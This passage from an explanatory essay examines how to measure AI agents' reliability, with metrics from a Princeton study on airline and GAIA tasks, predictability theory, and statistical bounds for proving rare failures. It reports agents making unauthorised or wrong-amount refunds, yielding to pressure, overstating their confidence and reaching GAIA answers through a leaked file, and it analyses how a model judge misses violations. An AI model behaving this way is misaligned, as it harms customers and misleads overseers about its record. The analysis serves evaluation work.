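They also report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73 for outcome consistency on the airline tasks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66. With three runs per task, though, that gap amounts to two tasks out of 26.

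### Robustness

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the requests reduces an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness score is 0.9.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format, for example when "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". But the tool failures were mild. In the published pseudocode, the program interrupts 20% of tool calls but retries each up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that made ten calls per task would see no faults in about four out of five tasks. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of how the airline's agent would cope if the booking system were down for an hour.

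Rewording had a larger effect. Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each request the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. On the reworded GAIA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from about 47% to 32%, for a score of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from about 79% to 70%, for a score of 0.88. The researchers suggest that rewording does less harm on the airline tasks because only a few sequences of actions are valid there, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may begin a completely different search.

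These ratios don't capture every change in behaviour. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks that it usually solves and solve ten that it usually fails, its accuracy would be unchanged and it would score 1. The ratios also depend on GPT-4o rewording the tasks faithfully. If GPT-4o left out a travel date, its error would lower the agent's score.

### Predictability

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They calculated three scores from these ratings.

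The calibration score is 1 minus the weighted average gap between average confidence and accuracy, with tasks grouped by stated confidence. The discrimination score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5. The third score, which the study uses as its overall measure of predictability, is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

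Newer models were generally better calibrated, but their stated confidence did not consistently become better at distinguishing successes from failures. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's stated confidence was closer to its actual success rate but less useful for deciding which answers to check.

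The overall figure also rewards accuracy, which makes it a doubtful measure of predictability. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it could improve from 0.6 to 0.8 just by solving more tasks. A fairer test is to compare the agent with a forecaster who gives the agent's average accuracy as the confidence rating for every task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's own ratings scored 0.844, barely better than the 0.837 that forecaster would score. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the earlier model 0.695, which is worse than the 0.761 the forecaster would have scored.

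The ratings are also of limited use because the agents gave them after the task, and predictability means knowing in advance. A low rating could prompt the airline's staff to review a refund, but it would come too late to stop the refund from going out. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary users cannot see the internal workings of commercial models, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data. Other models or people could also make the forecast before the task starts.

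### Safety

For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On the airline tasks, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks, customers' private data and giving in to customers who pressed for exceptions. The compliance score is the share of runs with no violation. A second score measures severity by giving each run with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to the worst thing the agent did. The two combine as

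safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity weight)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6.4% of its airline runs, and the violations had an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. Older models did far worse. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its runs, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

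Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could have a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025.

The same problem exists within the safety score. An agent exactly at the airline's legal limit, with one violation of the highest severity per 10,000 tasks and no others, would score 0.9999. An agent with 40 such violations per 10,000 tasks would get the same score of 1.00 after rounding to two decimal places. The severity weights are also close together, with the worst violation counting only four times as much as a minor one, although a $2,000 unauthorised transaction costs 400 times as much as a $5 fee error.

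Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. GPT-4o scores each problem from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high" severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula counts a score of 7 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of clean runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 tasks, for the one real violation that the law allows. The airline could use such a judge to choose which records its staff should read, but the judge's results alone would not show compliance. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable and plan to check their safety metrics against human judgements.

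### Combining the scores

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across both sets of tasks, the 15 agents ranged from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small gains in reliability.

Part of that contrast comes from the reliability scale. Even weak agents score well on robustness, so the overall score starts high and has little room to rise. The least reliable agent failed 83% of tasks and the most reliable failed 25%, a reduction of about 70%. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score of 1 fell from 0.31 to 0.13 between the same two agents, a reduction of 58%. Measured this way, reliability still improved less than task success, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

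Equal weights are also a choice, and different weights could change the conclusion. Three of the agents scored as follows on the airline tasks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

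Claude 3 Haiku fails four tasks in five, but it fails them fairly consistently, and rewording the tasks cannot lower its success rate much because that rate is already low. If the overall score left out predictability, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 would tie at 0.86, although no airline would consider them equally dependable.

Equal overall scores can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each have a reliability of 0.84 averaged over both sets of tasks. But Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of only 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 and 0.81. The GAIA result would matter to a company that wanted a research assistant, but not much to an airline.

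A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a minimum for each metric instead of for the average. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a company might require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into ordinary use. They also think the requirements should be stricter for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without a reviewer.

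Older research on image recognition also supports using separate minimums. In a project funded by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford laboratory evaluated more than 500 models that identified animals, cancers in medical images or types of land use. It used five metrics: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of data unlike anything in training, calibration, and resistance to images altered to fool the model. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration.

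The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large, general collection of data. It improved the overall score by more than 10%, with a small loss of accuracy on familiar data. Language models all have extensive pre-training, so the image results may not apply directly to them. But the Princeton results show some of the same unevenness, as calibration and safety improved while consistency and discrimination mostly did not. CSET also concludes that unmeasured properties may not improve when measured ones do. For example, a company that trained its agent to score well on reworded requests could not assume that the agent would make fewer unauthorised refunds.

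### Few tasks and faulty tests

Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample, and repeating them helps less when a system fails the same tasks each time. For B, every run is a new trial, so five runs of each task give 130 trials, and its measured accuracy would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. For A, repeat runs of a task always match the first, so its measured accuracy would typically be off by about 8 points however often the testers repeated the 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's failures were mostly systematic, so the uncertainty in its figures is closer to A's. It trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on these tasks by two successes in 78 runs, which is far too small a difference to rank them.

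Mistakes in a test can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the correct answer looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 53% on all 50 of the original airline tasks and 72% on the 26 verified tasks. Its calibration score was 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.77 on the verified ones.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. The Princeton team found that its agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file that the test software had left accessible or in copies on the web. An agent that looks up the answer every time will appear both accurate and consistent. The team blocked access to both sources for the final version of the study.

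### Would better agents make these metrics unnecessary?

Arithmetic partly supports the objection that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. At any average accuracy a, outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, it can range from 0.36, as for B, to 1, as for A. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96. As agents become more accurate, this metric will therefore give a regulator less and less information beyond accuracy itself, even though Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy.

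At present, a more accurate agent is not always more reliable. On the Princeton tracker, an agent with 28% accuracy has a reliability of 0.76, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 53% accuracy, has 0.73. Accuracy also depends on what the test counts as success. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5.2, with 15 more successes, but it broke rules in five of 78 runs, compared with four for GPT-5.2. The difference in rule-breaking is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is less safe, but there is also no sign that its higher accuracy made it safer.

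## Can unpredictability be expressed as a number?

Predictability depends on the forecaster as well as the system, so any measure of it must be defined for a particular kind of forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average prediction error that any predictor of a given type can achieve within a given budget.

### The formula

For a system that handles one request at a time and remembers nothing between requests, the unpredictability Q is

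Q = the minimum, over all p̂ in F_b, of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

where

- i is the request, s is the system and u is the user;
- V is the outcome that someone wants to predict, such as whether the task succeeds, and v is the outcome that occurs;
- p̂ is a predictor, which turns what it knows about i, s and u into a probability for each outcome;
- F is the family of predictors that may compete, such as simple formulas or small neural networks, and b is their budget of data, computing time, memory or features;
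- S is a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty, and E is the average penalty over the tasks and outcomes that arise in use.

The scoring rule must be "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If an agent has an 80% chance of success, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while forecasts of 60% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.20.

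The full formula replaces the single request with a history of everything the systems and users have done so far, and replaces V with the outcome at a later time, t + h, where h is the prediction horizon. The history matters if an agent remembers earlier conversations, or if customers change what they ask for as they learn what the agent can do. The horizon is close to zero when a customer's request is already on the screen, and long when a software company wants to predict how many hours an AI assistant will save over the next six months.

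A longer horizon can make a system less predictable even if the system doesn't change. Once the airline has a request, it can predict A's result by checking for a second currency. But in January it can't know what the first customer on 1 July will want, so its best forecast is an 80% chance that A will serve that customer correctly, and A's unpredictability rises from 0 to 0.16.

### One agent, several scores

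Partial knowledge gives a score between these two values. Suppose a program looks for the word "euro", which appears in half of the two-currency requests and in no others. It forecasts certain failure for the 10% of tasks that contain the word and an 8 in 9 chance of success for the rest. Its Brier score on A is 0.9 × 8/9 × 1/9, or about 0.089.

| What the predictor can recognise | Score on A | Score on B |
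|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the average success rate | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The word "euro" | 0.089 | 0.16 |
| Every two-currency booking | 0 | 0.16 |

A behaves identically in all three rows, so the number depends on both the system and the observer. A regulator who saw only the first row could not tell that more study would help with A but not with B.

The same effect appears in real data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that included navigation tasks. Forecasting success from the average of all the agents gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average reduced it to 0.176. A model that also used the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154, and using all the recorded features improved the score only slightly, to 0.148.

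If the family included every possible program, any system that always gave the same result in the same circumstances would have an unpredictability of zero, because some program would reproduce its results exactly. An airline that could not find that program would still be unable to predict the system. In practice, researchers can score only the predictors they have tried, so a measured value is an upper estimate. A value of 0.12, for example, would fall if someone trained a better predictor.

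Unpredictability depends on the predictor, which makes it awkward to use in regulation. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) argues that the value of a risk metric should not depend on who measures it. Unpredictability can meet this condition only if everyone uses the same predictor, or at least the same rules for building one. Fuel consumption similarly depends on the driver, so car testers have every car follow a standard driving cycle.

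### A system that always fails scores zero

An agent that fails every task has zero unpredictability, and so does one that moves money without approval on every task. Both would pass any limit on unpredictability.

The same problem arises with less extreme agents. If a forecaster cannot tell one task from another, the best possible Brier score is r(1 − r), where r is the failure rate, and this is the same for r and 1 − r. An agent that made a serious unauthorised transaction on 1 task in 10,000 and an agent that made one on 9,999 tasks in 10,000 would both score about 0.0001.

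Piorkowski and colleagues also want a metric to improve when the system improves, but unpredictability can get worse. If an agent goes from solving no tasks to solving a random half of them, its unpredictability rises from 0 to 0.25, the highest possible value when the outcome is success or failure.

The Brier score also changes little when forecasters gain useful knowledge about rare failures. Suppose an agent is exactly at the airline's legal limit, and an engineer discovers that all its unauthorised transactions happen within a particular 1% of tasks, such as refunds on group bookings. The airline could prevent these transactions by giving those tasks to its staff, yet the discovery improves the Brier score by only 1%. It would improve the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, by about 45%, because that rule penalises forecasters much more when an event they considered nearly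 impossible happens. A regulator concerned with rare harm would have reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

### Limiting use to the predictable region

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* combines predictability with success by defining a "validity envelope", the largest part of the task distribution with expected success of at least ω and prediction loss of at most σ.

For A, single-currency bookings form such a region. B has no such region if ω is above 0.8.

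The condition on prediction loss is needed because the formula calculates expected success from the forecasts rather than actual results. A predictor that gave B a 99% chance on every task would satisfy an ω of 0.95, but its Brier score would be about 0.196, so a σ of 0.05 would rule it out.

A threshold on average success also lets a region include tasks that the agent is certain to fail. With an ω of 0.95, the largest region for A contains about 420 such tasks, along with the 8,000 in 10,000 that it solves. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum chance of success on each task. The airline would then use a "reject rule" and keep a request from the agent whenever the forecast chance of success fell below the minimum.

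Researchers tried a lenient rule of this kind with four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on data-reformatting tasks. A small outside predictor rejected any task on which it gave the model less than a 1% chance of success. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, this avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the accepted tasks was 69%, compared with 55% without the rule. A higher minimum would have removed more failures, but also more correct answers.

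A permit for agent A might cover refunds of up to $500, in one currency, for customers who have passed an identity check. A separate program would inspect each request before A began and send any the permit didn't cover to staff. The permit would specify this program and how often it could wrongly let a request through. It would also require new tests after any change to the agent or the program, since behaviour can change after release.

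The permit has to cover the screening program because A's perfect record depends on it. In 10,000 requests, 2,000 involve two currencies. If the program catches 99% of these, it lets 20 through, and A fails all 20. If one of those failures is a serious unauthorised transaction, the rate is 1 in the 8,020 tasks A handles, which is above the legal limit.

The check could also come after the agent has drafted a refund but before the airline pays it. Success is easier to predict at this stage because the predictor can use the draft as input. However, the airline must run the agent even on hopeless tasks, and it must prevent the agent from paying anyone until the check is complete.

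### People as predictors

People, the system itself or a separate trained model can make the forecasts. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how well people make them. They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. In a survey, people estimated how difficult such questions were.

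Models generally failed more often on questions that people considered hard, but they also failed on easy ones. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. A model may fail to add 3,913 and 92 even though a person who has seen it add 50-digit numbers would reasonably expect it to succeed.

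In a second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as difficult. Such mistakes were rare only for easy sums and some anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, so it is weak evidence about how airline staff would do with a current agent. Still, a regulator should test whether staff can spot an agent's errors before counting their review as a safeguard.

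People may be better at judging how difficult a question is than at judging the answer. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models forecast the results of scientific experiments and were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

### The system's own forecast

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether Llama, GPT and Claude models could forecast their own success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated in advance its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

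The airline can partly correct for this kind of overconfidence. If an agent solves 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 90% chance of solving, the airline can read "90%" as 70%. Such adjustments do not help if the agent is equally confident about tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail. In the Princeton tests, newer agents had not consistently improved at telling these tasks apart.

The researchers excluded models that reason before answering, or set their reasoning allowance to zero, because such a model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning before stating its confidence, which would then no longer be a forecast. A regulator would have the same problem with many current agents, and would have to specify how much work an agent may do before it gives its estimate.

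In the GPT-3 experiment, the largest version's own confidence predicted its success better than the outside predictor did, with a Brier score of 0.096 compared with 0.125. A constant forecast of the model's average accuracy would have scored about 0.21. The ranking was the same for the smaller versions. But self-assessment required running GPT-3 on every task, whereas the outside predictor could reject a task without running the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds that later training, including training on human preferences, can damage a model's calibration, so an update could make its confidence ratings misleading.

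### Separate predictors and general ability scales

An outside predictor needs to know which features of a task matter. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more on scales such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

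Models' abilities are measured on the same scales as the demands of questions. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half of the questions at level 4. One DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It solved 90.5% of a set of school-level maths problems that typically demand 0 to 2 on those scales, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems that demand around 4 or 5.

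For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple predictor of whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's ratings and how hard its answer was to guess. Discrimination between successes and failures averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks in the training data, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new tests. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question scores 0.5.

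The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of a question. It matched the simple predictor on familiar tasks, but its score dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new tests. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that training it took 300 hours for each model on a graphics processor, while the simple predictor took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

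These scores would be useful to an airline but would not bring it near its legal limit. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the predictor's scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. If the airline lets a fifth of the tasks the agent could have solved go to staff, a predictor with a discrimination of 0.84 also flags about 71% of the failures. The agent's success rate on the remaining tasks rises to about 92%. At 0.75, these figures are about 54% and 88%. Even at 0.84, the agent would fail about 800 of every 10,000 tasks left to it.

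The scales have other limits for this purpose. The study covered language models answering questions, not agents that use tools, and its strongest model was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Few test questions were hard enough to make the best models fail, so there was little evidence about where those models fail. On unfamiliar tests in the preprint, discrimination fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The predictors also forecast whether an answer was correct, not whether it was safe. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues invite others to add scales for safety, and the airline would need one for how much a request increases the chance that an agent skips a confirmation.

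Nobody has shown that one kind of predictor is always best. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues state that a model's own uncertainty estimates are no better than outside predictors, but in the GPT-3 experiment the model's own estimates were slightly better. For a regulator, an outside predictor has the practical advantage that it can stay the same when companies replace their models, although it would need new test results for each new model.

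### What a limit would have to specify

Suppose a law said only that an agent's unpredictability must not exceed 0.05. An agent that moved money without approval on a random 1 task in 20 would score 0.0475 and comply. The regulator would therefore need to set a separate limit on the failure rate. It would also need to specify which outcome to forecast, because a predictor that is good at forecasting successful tasks may be useless for forecasting unauthorised transactions, and vice versa.

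The law would also have to specify who supplies the predictor. With a standard predictor that could not recognise currencies, A would score 0.16 and fail, although the airline could easily avoid all of A's errors. If companies could submit their own predictors, they would have a reason to study how their systems fail, but the regulator would have to test each predictor on tasks that the company had not seen. Approval would then apply to the agent and the predictor as a pair.

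The predictor should be tested with the same information the airline will have in daily use. A predictor that reads a customer's full booking history might score well in a test, but the score would be misleading if privacy rules kept that history from the live system. The horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast. The airline needs a forecast before the agent acts if it is to send a request to staff, and it needs a forecast of how many requests will fail next month to plan that month's shifts.

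Finally, the score depends on the mix of tasks. If two-currency bookings rose from 20% to 40% of requests and a forecaster still gave every task an 80% chance of success, A's score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.28, while B's would stay at 0.16. A company could improve its score by choosing easy tests. If half the tasks were baggage questions that an agent always answered correctly, and the other half were like B's, a predictor that recognised the baggage questions would score 0.08. The regulator could address both problems by drawing the test tasks from the airline's own records and repeating the test when customers' requests change.

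## How much testing shows that serious failures are rare enough?

A regulator can limit how often an agent fails without being able to forecast any particular failure, but someone must still show that the agent meets the limit. Testing against the airline's limit of one serious unauthorised transaction per 10,000 tasks requires far more tasks than current agent tests contain. For example, GPT-5.5's airline scores appear to be based on 78 runs. Even if an agent completed 78 runs without a serious violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be almost 4%, nearly 400 times the limit.

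### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent makes a serious unauthorised transaction with probability p on every task, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

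p ≈ 3/n

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula requires about 29,960 failure-free tasks, and the approximation gives 30,000.

An agent that fails during the test can still pass, but only if the test is longer. With one failure, the bound is the value of p at which the agent would have a 5% chance of failing at most once. The table shows how many tasks the airline would need and how often two agents with failure rates below the limit would pass.

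| Serious failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

An agent with a tenth of the failure rate the law allows would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, so a company that trusts its agent has a reason to pay for a longer test.

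The company must choose the number of tasks before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 29,960 tasks, extends the test to 47,400 after one failure, and again to 63,000 after a second. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the legal limit would then have about a 9% chance of passing at some point, rather than 5%.

Running thirty thousand tasks is a lot of testing, but it is feasible. If each task takes five minutes in a simulated booking system, 100 copies of the agent could finish them all in 25 hours.

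### One failure in a billion hours

By the same calculation, showing that a system meets aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, one per billion flight-hours, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of testing on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing therefore cannot establish such rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

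Engineers also fix the cause of each failure they count, and can use the trend to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

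Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

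Neither paper rules out testing for less strict limits. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could verify even the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months. The airline's agents can also be tested faster than they are used, and their limit is much less strict.

Littlewood and Strigini don't conclude that strict limits are meaningless. A rate of one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement for one system among many. Strigini (2025) notes in *A brief update on inevitable doubt* that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. But it is difficult to show beforehand that a new system will be that safe.

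### Self-driving cars

Cars are an intermediate case, because deaths are rare per mile but minor crashes are not. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for injuries, and the same cars could drive that far in two months.

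These are minimum figures, because no real fleet is perfect. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. If they caused only 5% fewer deaths, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before selling the cars.

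Ten years later, one fleet has a long enough record to compare with these figures. Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is just short of the 275-million-mile minimum for deaths, which applies only if there were none. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Counting that death, for which the Waymo car may not have been at fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

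The record on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841, which implies about 185 crashes compared with an expected 1,025. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a difference of 55, which implies three crashes compared with an expected 58. Three is a small number, but chance alone could hardly explain the gap. The 95% upper bound for three observed crashes is about 7.8, so the reduction would still be at least 87% if the human figure is right.

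Evidence for a single city is weaker. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles for Waymo in Phoenix, compared with 0.10 for human drivers. Over Waymo's 68.6 million miles there, those rates imply about one crash for Waymo and seven for human drivers. With only one crash, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's expected number is 4.7, so the true reduction could be as small as about a third.

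The figure for human drivers is also an estimate. Waymo builds it from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates, and applies a 32% correction to injury crashes because people don't report them all. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out motorways, that it hardly ever snows in these cities, and that Waymo cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. Some critics also object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This objection matters more for judging whether the software drives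 better than a person would in the same car than for judging whether Waymo makes the streets safer.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, supports the main result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives overall crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The institute's president also warned that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

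Waymo collected most of this evidence by operating on public roads, so other people bore some of the risk before anyone knew how large it was. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies for this reason. The airline could likewise limit an agent to refunds of up to $50 for its first 30,000 tasks, with staff checking every one, before allowing larger payments.

### Related tasks count for less

The figure of 29,960 assumes that each task is an independent trial. Test writers often break this assumption by writing one situation, such as a refund for a cancelled flight, and varying the names, dates and amounts. An agent that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others.

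Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of related tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. A ρ of 0 means related tasks fail independently, and a ρ of 1 means they all succeed or all fail together. Suppose the airline tests 2,996 situations in ten versions each, for 29,960 tasks, and finds no serious failures.

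| Correlation within each group | Effective sample | 95% upper bound per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 15,770 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5,450 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2,996 | 10 |

A test without failures can't show which row applies, because there are no failures to compare. The airline could look at the clustering of more common mistakes, such as wrong booking fees, and assume that serious ones cluster similarly. Otherwise, counting situations rather than tasks would be safest.

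Failures can also cluster in daily use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. If these events were independent and each company's rate followed a steady trend, the monthly counts would vary by a predictable amount. Waymo's counts varied twice as much as expected and Pony AI's three times as much, while the other two companies' counts varied about as expected. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the decline from chance. Changes in routes or weather might also explain some of the extra variation, but a margin of error that didn't allow for it would still be too narrow.

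### Missed violations

A test can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If a judge catches a share s of serious violations, the test detects them at a rate of s × p rather than p, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If the judge misses half of the violations, the upper bound on the violation rate doubles. After 29,960 tasks with no detected violation, the airline could claim only that the rate was below 2 in 10,000. It would need about 59,900 such tasks to show that the rate was within the legal limit. If the tasks also came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the bound from the original 29,960 tasks would be about 11 in 10,000.

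The airline has to measure s too. Suppose its staff hide 20 known violations among the records and the judge finds 10. The observed value of s is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is only 30%, and using the lower bound raises the requirement to about 99,000 tasks. Hiding more violations would take less work than running so many extra tasks.

Staff could read the records themselves, but at two minutes each, 29,960 records would take about 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli noted that with ordinary software, too, checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. For many AI systems, there is no settled right answer to check against. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often rely instead on expert consensus, or on showing that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. The airline usually avoids this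 problem because it can establish whether a customer approved a payment.

### Different customers and changed software

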